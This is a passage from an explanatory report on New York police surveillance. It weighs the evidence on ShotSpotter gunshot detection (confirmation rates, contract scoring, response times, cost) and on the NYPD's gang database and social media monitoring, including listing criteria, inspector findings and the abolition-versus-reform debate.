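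The inspectors could link only 1,056 alerts to a stop, in which officers detained someone. Of those, 23 per cent led to at least one arrest and 14 per cent to at least one gun. Taken literally, S.T.O.P.'s summary wrongly implies that these stops almost never turned up a gun, though the report gives the correct rates later.

Even the rates per alert are probably too low. The inspectors counted only arrests and guns that appeared in stop reports bearing the alert's event number, so they left out guns that officers found lying in an empty street. VerBruggen (2025) used later Chicago police data in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute. He counted roughly 500 arrests and 500 guns from more than 33,000 alerts in 2024, or about one of each per 66 alerts.

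Chicago police recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 ShotSpotter alerts, or 9.1 per cent of all alerts and 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. The inspectors concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the data were incomplete, which the inspectors had acknowledged.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found some support for S.T.O.P.'s concern about how alerts affect policing. It sampled 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a specific alert. In ten, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for making the stop or for how they handled it.

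### The New York records

Two later studies used the NYPD's own tracking data. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers July and September 2022 and the first six months of 2023. In each of these months, police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts. The auditors chose the months deliberately and cautioned against projecting the results to other periods.

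Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender office, obtained nine years of the same records under FOIL and published its analysis in December 2024. It opposes ShotSpotter, but the confirmation rate it found is close to the auditors'. The table shows both alongside the Chicago figures, whose arrest and gun counts come only from stop reports.

| Study | Alerts | Evidence of gunfire or gun crime | Arrest | Gun recovered |
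|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 50,176 (January 2020 to May 2021) | 9.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| New York City Comptroller | 940 (June 2023) | 13% | Not given | Not given |
| Brooklyn Defender Services | 75,266 (March 2015 to August 2024) | 16.6% | 0.7% | Under 0.9% |

The auditors estimated that in June 2023 police spent 427 hours at scenes where they could not confirm a shooting. With two officers at each scene, that comes to 854 officer-hours, roughly the monthly work of five full-time officers in a force of 36,000. This time costs much less than the ShotSpotter subscription.

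Brooklyn Defender Services writes that the city spent $45,552,780 on alerts that led to nothing. That figure is the $54.6 million contract multiplied by 83.43 per cent, the share of alerts that police did not confirm. But the city pays by the area covered, not by the alert, so it would not have saved that sum if the company had sent only confirmed alerts.

### What an unconfirmed alert means

Quagliata wrote in *In NYC, ShotSpotter Still Doesn’t Work*, a July 2024 newsletter for S.T.O.P., that the Comptroller had found "false alarms 87% of the time". That figure counts unresolved alerts as false alarms. In June 2023, the month with the detailed breakdown, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings and classed 47 as unfounded, meaning that they attributed the noise to something else, such as firecrackers. They could not settle the other 771. Comptroller Brad Lander also blurred the distinction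 between unfounded and unresolved alerts when he described officers "chasing down car backfires and construction noise" in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024).

Officers often find no evidence of real gunfire, because a revolver keeps its casings, a shooter may pick them up, or officers may miss them in the dark. The share of June alerts that were correct ranges from 13 per cent, if none of the unsettled alerts was a gunshot, to 95 per cent, if all of them were. Even the lower figure assumes that every confirmed alert was real, but the NYPD counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and callers, like the software, can mistake a firework for a gun.

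Brooklyn Defender Services found that alerts rise by 200 to 250 per cent around the Fourth of July while the confirmation rate falls, which suggests that many of the extra alerts are fireworks. It also argues that low confirmation rates across many cities point to a fault in the technology rather than in police searches, but this is less convincing because the rates are not low everywhere. VerBruggen cites an analysis from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in which 43 per cent of alerts produced distinct evidence of gunfire and only 1 per cent were proven false.

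Quagliata also follows a warning about false alarms with the case of Adam Toledo, the 13-year-old whom a Chicago officer shot dead in 2021 after a ShotSpotter alert. Quagliata is right that Toledo's hands were empty when he was shot, but by VerBruggen's account he had been holding a gun less than a second earlier, and a 911 caller had reported the same shots. The case is evidence of the danger of sending police to real gunfire rather than the danger of false alarms.

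### A contract that counts only misses

The NYPD's contract sets a target score of 90 per cent, which the company has generally met. The score is the number of alerts sent, divided by the sum of that number and the number of shootings the system missed or wrongly dismissed. A needless alert raises the score slightly, because it adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 confirmed shootings and dismissed five more, for a score of 78 per cent (105 divided by 135). The formula counts every alert as a success but counts a miss only when police know that a shooting occurred. Another 165 false alerts, such as for slammed doors, would therefore have raised the score to 90 per cent (270 divided by 300). Across 2022, ShotSpotter sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 213 shootings, for a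 score of 88 per cent. If police confirmed a fifth of those alerts as shootings, the highest monthly rate in the citywide audit, ShotSpotter detected about 59 per cent of the confirmed shootings in its Manhattan coverage areas.

Misses should be penalised more heavily than needless dispatches, because a missed shooting can lead to a death, while a needless dispatch usually wastes half an hour. But this contract doesn't penalise needless dispatches at all. There is no sign that the company inflates its numbers, and its reviewers dismiss most of the sounds they receive. When they are unsure, though, sending the alert is safer for the company. July 2022 had the lowest contract score of the fiscal year but the highest confirmation rate in the auditors' sample, which shows how little the score reflects needless dispatches.

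In 2022 the company met its target in every borough except Manhattan, and in the first half of 2023 it met the target in all five. SoundThinking (2025) reports an average monthly "accuracy rate" of 94 per cent in New York for 2024. The company's reference to the 90 per cent requirement suggests that this is the contract score, which does not measure the share of alerts that were gunfire.

### Placement and response times

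The auditors largely accepted the NYPD's explanation of where it put the sensors. The first 14 precincts to get them, all in Brooklyn and the Bronx, included nine with some of the city's highest numbers of shootings in 2014. The department initially left out five other precincts with high numbers, then added them between 2016 and 2018. S.T.O.P. argues that the NYPD uses biased police data to decide where sensors go, but victims and witnesses report many shootings. The 2014 figures also predate the first sensors, so ShotSpotter alerts could not have inflated them.

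Needless dispatches still affect racial groups unequally. Brooklyn Defender Services calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93 per cent more unconfirmed alerts than the city average, while white and Asian residents live in precincts with about 50 per cent fewer. The NYPD denies any disparate impact in its 2026 policy, but the key sentence refers to the risks of its "UAS", short for unmanned aircraft systems, or drones. The NYPD seems to have copied the sentence from another policy, which supports S.T.O.P.'s complaint about stock language.

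Faster response is the system's best-supported benefit. In June 2023, officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots. That difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is well short of the five minutes the company advertised. The NYPD points out that people may hesitate before calling, but the comparison also omits the average of 43 seconds ShotSpotter took to send an alert. Measured from the shot, ShotSpotter's lead was 55 seconds plus however long the caller waited.

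Studies elsewhere have found similar gains in speed but little effect on crime. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that median response time fell by 1.2 minutes in a North Carolina pilot. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents there, while people called 911 about 50 of them. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn't reduce crime* describes research by criminologist Eric Piza, who found that police in Kansas City and Chicago arrived faster but gun violence did not fall and no more shootings were solved. Pittsburgh's controller reached much the same conclusion in August 2025, Burdelski (2025) reported in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*. But VerBruggen argues that many such studies are too imprecise to rule out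 a small reduction in homicides, which could be enough to justify the cost.

Chicago turned off its ShotSpotter system in September 2024. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project reported that emergency response times had since improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that lost sensors. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that removing ShotSpotter caused the improvement. The same objection would apply to such a comparison if it favoured ShotSpotter.

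### The 2025 renewal

The Comptroller's auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The department refused, saying an evaluation could not be done in time and that "non-renewal of ShotSpotter services may endanger the public". It also argued that the mere presence of officers responding to alerts deters crime, but conceded that this effect is hard to measure.

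On 5 February 2025, New York City Comptroller Lander declined to register the renewal. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) attributes the decision to procedural flaws, mainly an extra one-year option that city rules did not allow, and not to the audit. Thirteen days later, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The original contract allowed a term running to December 2027.

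The new price is about $606,000 a month. If June 2023 was a typical month, the city pays roughly $5,000 for each confirmed shooting that ShotSpotter reports. Nobody called 911 about 33 of that month's 122 confirmed shootings, and if only those 33 are counted, the city pays about $18,000 for each.

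## The gang database and social media monitoring

SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, also developed the NYPD's Criminal Group Database, or gang database. Since 2013 the department has used it to list people it alleges belong to gangs or to smaller groups called crews, along with their photographs, aliases, addresses and associates. S.T.O.P. wants the city to abolish the database. The group also campaigns against police monitoring of social media, which now supplies most of the database's new names.

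The NYPD describes a listing as an investigative lead. It is not proof of a crime, and an officer may not stop or arrest anyone because of it alone. Only authorised staff can open the database, but an officer who looks someone up in the DAS can see whether that person is listed and under which group.

### Getting onto the list and off it

NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), the impact and use policy revised on 4 February 2026, allows police to add a person to the database in two ways. They can add someone who acknowledges membership in a criminal group to an officer or on their own social media account. During an investigation, they can also add someone they reasonably believe is a member if two "independent and reliable sources" identify the person as one. Neither source may be the nominating officer, and police must give a substantive explanation for their belief.

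Only the Intelligence Bureau, the borough narcotics commands and the Gun Violence Suppression units can nominate people for the database. The nominating officer writes a narrative and attaches evidence, which a supervisor reviews. The department's Social Media Analysis and Research Team and its supervisor then approve or reject the nomination, or ask for more analysis. If the person is under 18, the nominating officer must notify a parent or guardian within 60 days, unless this would interfere with an active investigation. The policy does not require anyone to notify a nominated adult.

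The department reviews minors' entries every two years and adults' entries every three. It must remove people unless they are in custody, are on parole or probation, or have an unsealed arrest for a violent crime, a weapon or a crime that furthered the group's activities. Once it removes someone, its computer systems permanently hide the earlier listing. There is no appeal process.

The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (“OIG-NYPD”) Reviews NYPD’s* (2025) gives the latest official count of people in the gang database, 8,563 in October 2025. The database had 13,989 people in June 2024 and about 34,000 when it began. In the most recent racial breakdown, from June 2024, 70.5 per cent of those listed were Black, 28.2 per cent Hispanic and 0.6 per cent white. Of everyone listed that month, 11 per cent were minors when police added them.

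### One teenager, two sets of rules

Sam, a hypothetical 16-year-old, lives in a Brooklyn public housing complex. Two of his friends there are already in the database. He posts a photo of the three of them in the courtyard, wearing blue, with an emoji that police associate with a local crew. The NYPD narrowed its criteria in October 2023, so how much of this counts against him depends on the date.

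| Evidence about Sam | Before October 2023 | Under the February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| He is often in a courtyard that police call a gang location, with friends who are listed | Enough for a listing | Not enough by itself |
| He often wears the crew's colour and is often in that courtyard | Enough for a listing | Not enough by itself |
| He posts the crew's emoji on his own account | Enough, if police read it as self-admission | Enough, if police read it as self-admission |
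| Two officers say they know him as a member | Enough, with a reasonable belief | Enough, if neither nominated him and the belief is explained |

Under the current rules, a detective could nominate Sam based on the post. An internal NYPD memorandum quoted by the city's inspectors treats "language and symbols demonstrating membership" as an admission. The detective attaches the link and a screenshot, and the supervisors approve. Nobody has to speak to Sam or suspect him of a particular crime. If he stays out of trouble, he should come off the list at 18. Until then, the policy gives him no way to argue that the emoji was a joke, although the department can start an early review itself.

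Even if he posted nothing, his friendships could still count against him. The two sources can be officers from his precinct or the school safety division, who may believe he is a gang member largely because they have seen him with his friends. The inspectors found a similar case from after the 2023 change. Police had seen a minor with alleged gang members on social media and attached three photographs, two of which showed the minor alone. The entry relied on two sources, one of whom was the nominating officer. The 2026 policy would not allow that officer to count as a source.

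### *Guilt by Association*

Ratto, Loshkajian and Manis (2023) made S.T.O.P.'s case against such databases in *Guilt by Association*, published in September, five weeks before the NYPD changed its criteria. They argue that the criteria describe ordinary life in some neighbourhoods, such as knowing one's neighbours, wearing certain colours or wishing a Facebook friend a happy birthday. Police apply them almost entirely to Black and Latino youths. Ratto and colleagues therefore see the database as a continuation of stop-and-frisk, the NYPD practice of stopping and searching people in the street. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the way the department then carried out stop-and-frisk was unconstitutional.

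The NYPD replies that the list reflects who belongs to gangs in New York. The racial figures can't show whether this is true, because there is no independent count of gang members to compare them with. But the list is 99 per cent Black and Hispanic in a city where those groups are about half the population, and the department's assurance that it prohibits profiling doesn't adequately explain the difference.

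S.T.O.P. also claims that a listing leads to false arrest and harsher prosecution. Its main New York example is a 2016 raid in the Bronx, after which federal prosecutors charged 120 people under conspiracy laws. Nearly half were not alleged to be gang members, and 35 were convicted in connection with acts no more serious than selling marijuana. One defendant, an MBA student named Kraig Lewis, spent 22 months in jail. These facts are good evidence that gang prosecutions can sweep too widely, but they don't show that the database caused the arrests. Lewis believes he was in the database. Prosecutors called another man a gang member after police found a folding knife on him, and S.T.O.P. writes only that a listing was the "likely" reason.

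The evidence on deportation comes mostly from other databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, keeps its own gang records, and immigration agencies searched Chicago's police database more than 32,000 times. The NYPD's policy forbids sharing entries for immigration enforcement, but it lets the department confirm a listing to other, unspecified agencies during joint gang investigations. In one of five incidents examined in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Examined Five Incidents and Identified One Where an NYPD Officer Violated* (2025), an officer broke the city's limits on helping with civil immigration enforcement. That incident makes S.T.O.P.'s fear reasonable, but it is not a documented case of the gang database leading to a deportation.

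Ratto and colleagues are also wrong that the NYPD had "no mechanism for removal at all". The department reviewed entries and removed people, as the falling total shows. But it did not give people a way to seek their own removal, and it still doesn't.

They want abolition because they think each of the usual safeguards would leave much of the harm in place. People who appeal must still clear their own names. Automatic deletion removes the label only after years, and audits catch only some mistakes. Better criteria would not stop an officer from seeing gang activity when Black teenagers sit on a stoop but not when white teenagers do. They add that police departments have shown little will to reform, citing Chicago, where inspectors found in 2021 that police had fallen "critically short" of promises made two years earlier.

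The argument about safeguards is strong if the database has little value, but if the database prevents shootings, some remaining error might be tolerable, as it is with other police records. In response, S.T.O.P. cites a study that found California's shared gang database had not reduced gang crime in Los Angeles, but this is weak evidence about New York.

### What the inspectors could establish

OIG-NYPD's *An Investigation into NYPD’s Criminal Group Database* (2023) followed more than four years of work. The inspectors interviewed police, advocates and legal experts, compared policies in more than three dozen jurisdictions, and examined the records of 494 people added to the database between 2018 and 2022. They found no evidence that being listed had harmed anyone.

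The inspectors offered three possible explanations. A listing may do no harm. Gang labels also appear in other NYPD records, so it is hard to trace an injury to the database. And people who don't know they are listed can't easily report its effects on them. Amsterdam News (2023) pointed out that the inspectors had not looked into any listed person's background to see whether the listing had hurt them. S.T.O.P. welcomed the report but condemned the statement about harm. The finding is best read as leaving open whether being listed causes harm. The inspectors did find that fear of the database had damaged trust in the police in some communities.

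The inspectors were much more definite about procedure. In about a tenth of the entries, one officer had filled two or more roles that should have belonged to different people. Only 18 of 211 completed reviews had taken place on time. The NYPD had also routinely refused to tell people whether they were listed. The Legal Aid Society had filed 423 requests for this information by August 2022 without success, although the department told the inspectors that it began disclosing more in late 2022.

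The inspectors made 17 recommendations. The NYPD accepted 11 in July 2023, put one under consideration and rejected five, including an appeal process for minors, more frequent reviews and an immediate review of every entry. That October it dropped association, location, clothing and tattoos as separate grounds for a listing. This change weakens S.T.O.P.'s claim that the department would not reform.

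For the October 2025 report, the inspectors checked whether the NYPD had kept its promises. They did not investigate harm again. They examined 148 people added after the rule change and a sample of 378 whose entries had come due for review. The additions had the following grounds:

| Grounds for the listing | People |
|---|---|
| Social media posts alone | 97 |
| Two sources | 31 |
| Admission to an officer | 13 |
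| Social media posts and sources | 7 |

Paperwork for the social media cases had improved, but the images in the files were too small for the inspectors to assess, so they relied on officers' descriptions of the posts. The report therefore does not show how many of the 97 people had claimed to belong to a gang and how many had only copied a friend's hand sign or quoted a song.

The cases based on sources were weaker. In 19 of the 31, the narratives lacked detail and seemed to have been cut and pasted, in one case with the wrong person's name left in. Four counted the nominating officer as one of the two sources. The department had completed none of the notices it was required to give parents. It had exempted 53 of the 80 minors among the new entries because of active investigations.

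In September 2025 the NYPD found 3,846 entries that its system had not put forward for review when they were due. Staff reviewed them and removed 3,478, or 90 per cent. The immediate review that the department had rejected in 2023 would probably have led to the removal of many of these people two years earlier. Police traced other late reviews to coding errors by the database's vendor, including one that gave 16- and 17-year-olds an extra year on the list.

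NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 of the new recommendations on 15 January. The policy published three weeks later includes several of them, such as quarterly audits of notices to parents and the rule on independent sources, but it omits the promised second reviewer for renewals. In the files the inspectors saw, the same person had signed as both the reporting officer and the supervisor.

The New York City Department of Investigation wrote in its April 2026 annual report that the NYPD had implemented, partly implemented or accepted in principle more than 75 per cent of all OIG-NYPD recommendations. That figure includes recommendations the NYPD has accepted but not carried out. In 2023, for example, the NYPD accepted the recommendation on notices to parents, but two years later it had not completed a single notice.

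### The case that it prevents shootings

Under Commissioner Tisch, the NYPD has defended the database mainly as a tool against gun violence. A spokesperson told Amsterdam News (2025) that police had used it to seize "hundreds of guns" and prevent shootings, and credited such tools with 2025's record lows in shootings and shooting victims. The reasoning is that gang shootings often lead to retaliation, so detectives who know the victim's group and its rivals can guess who may shoot next and where to send officers.

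The best public evidence that the list contains dangerous people is Dermot Shea's 2018 testimony to the City Council. Shea, then chief of detectives, said that 90 per cent of those listed had at least one felony arrest and half had at least one robbery arrest. These figures are evidence against the view that the list is mostly teenagers who wore the wrong colour. But they cover arrests, not convictions, and they don't show what the database adds to the arrest records police already have.

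The fall in shootings doesn't settle the question. Shootings reached a record low while the list shrank by 39 per cent, but the department removed most of the people who came off the list when it cleared the backlog in September 2025, so they were still listed for most of that period. Supporters would have to show that the database caused the fall, and the NYPD has published no such analysis. In 2023 it agreed to publish a statement explaining how the database contributes to public safety, but it had not done so by October 2025.

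### Fake accounts and software that reads posts

Seven in ten of the new listings relied at least partly on social media, so how police find and interpret posts matters. Anyone can read a public account. To see posts meant only for friends, an officer can create a fake account and send a friend request. Covert browsing tools, such as those the NYPD has bought from Ntrepid, help hide that the visitor is a police officer.

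To monitor social media on a larger scale, the NYPD has paid Voyager Labs about $3 million a year for analytic software that collects posts and maps the connections between accounts. Such a map can show that Sam often replies to two listed friends, but not whether they talk about a crew or about homework.

Voyager Labs has claimed that its software could assess a person's affinity for extremism from their posts and contacts, according to marketing material that the Brennan Center obtained from the Los Angeles police in 2021. There is no well-known independent test of such claims, and even a very accurate tool would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 account holders were planning violence, and the software classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag 95 of the 100 along with 4,995 people who were not planning violence. Fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would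 be a real threat.

Meta, which owns Facebook, sued Voyager in January 2023, alleging that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on over 600,000 users.

S.T.O.P. is also concerned about police surveillance of political protest. Records that it and Amnesty International won from the NYPD in 2025 show that police monitored protesters' posts. Police may need to read a public announcement of a march so they can close streets, but following a person because of their opinions is harder to justify. The NYPD's rules allow only its intelligence staff to investigate political activity, under the Handschu guidelines, which came out of a lawsuit over police spying on activists in the 1960s and 1970s.

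### From abolition to reform

S.T.O.P. supports a state bill, the STOP FAKES Act, that would bar police from using fake social media accounts. S.T.O.P. and its allies have looked mainly to the City Council and the mayor for action on the gang database. In *GANGS Coalition Responds to NYPD-IG Gang Policing Report* (2025), the G.A.N.G.S. Coalition, an alliance of organisers, lawyers and affected families, cited the October findings in urging the Council to pass Intro 798, which would have abolished the database and prohibited a replacement. The bill lapsed when the Council's session ended that December, and supporters reintroduced it as Intro 460.

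Zohran Mamdani had backed abolishing the gang database before he became mayor in January 2026. S.T.O.P. addressed him the next month in "Dear Mamdani", part of its campaign for him to cut back police surveillance. In April he switched to supporting reform, which is close to the NYPD's own position. Reform advocates have since made a similar complaint about his proposal for the Strategic Response Group, a unit that polices protests. Donaldson and Sterne (2026) reported in November, in *Police reform advocates charge Mamdani’s plan to dismantle the SRG doesn’t go*, that the advocates thought the proposal was too weak.

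The choice between reform and abolition matters because the current safeguards exist only in NYPD policy. The department could restore the old criteria without a Council vote, as long as it published the change. Intro 460 would take that decision away from the department. Civil rights groups filed a federal lawsuit in April 2025 that could do the same, arguing that the database unconstitutionally discriminates against Black and Latino New Yorkers. It is unclear how far the lawsuit, Intro 460 or the STOP FAKES Act had advanced by December 2026.
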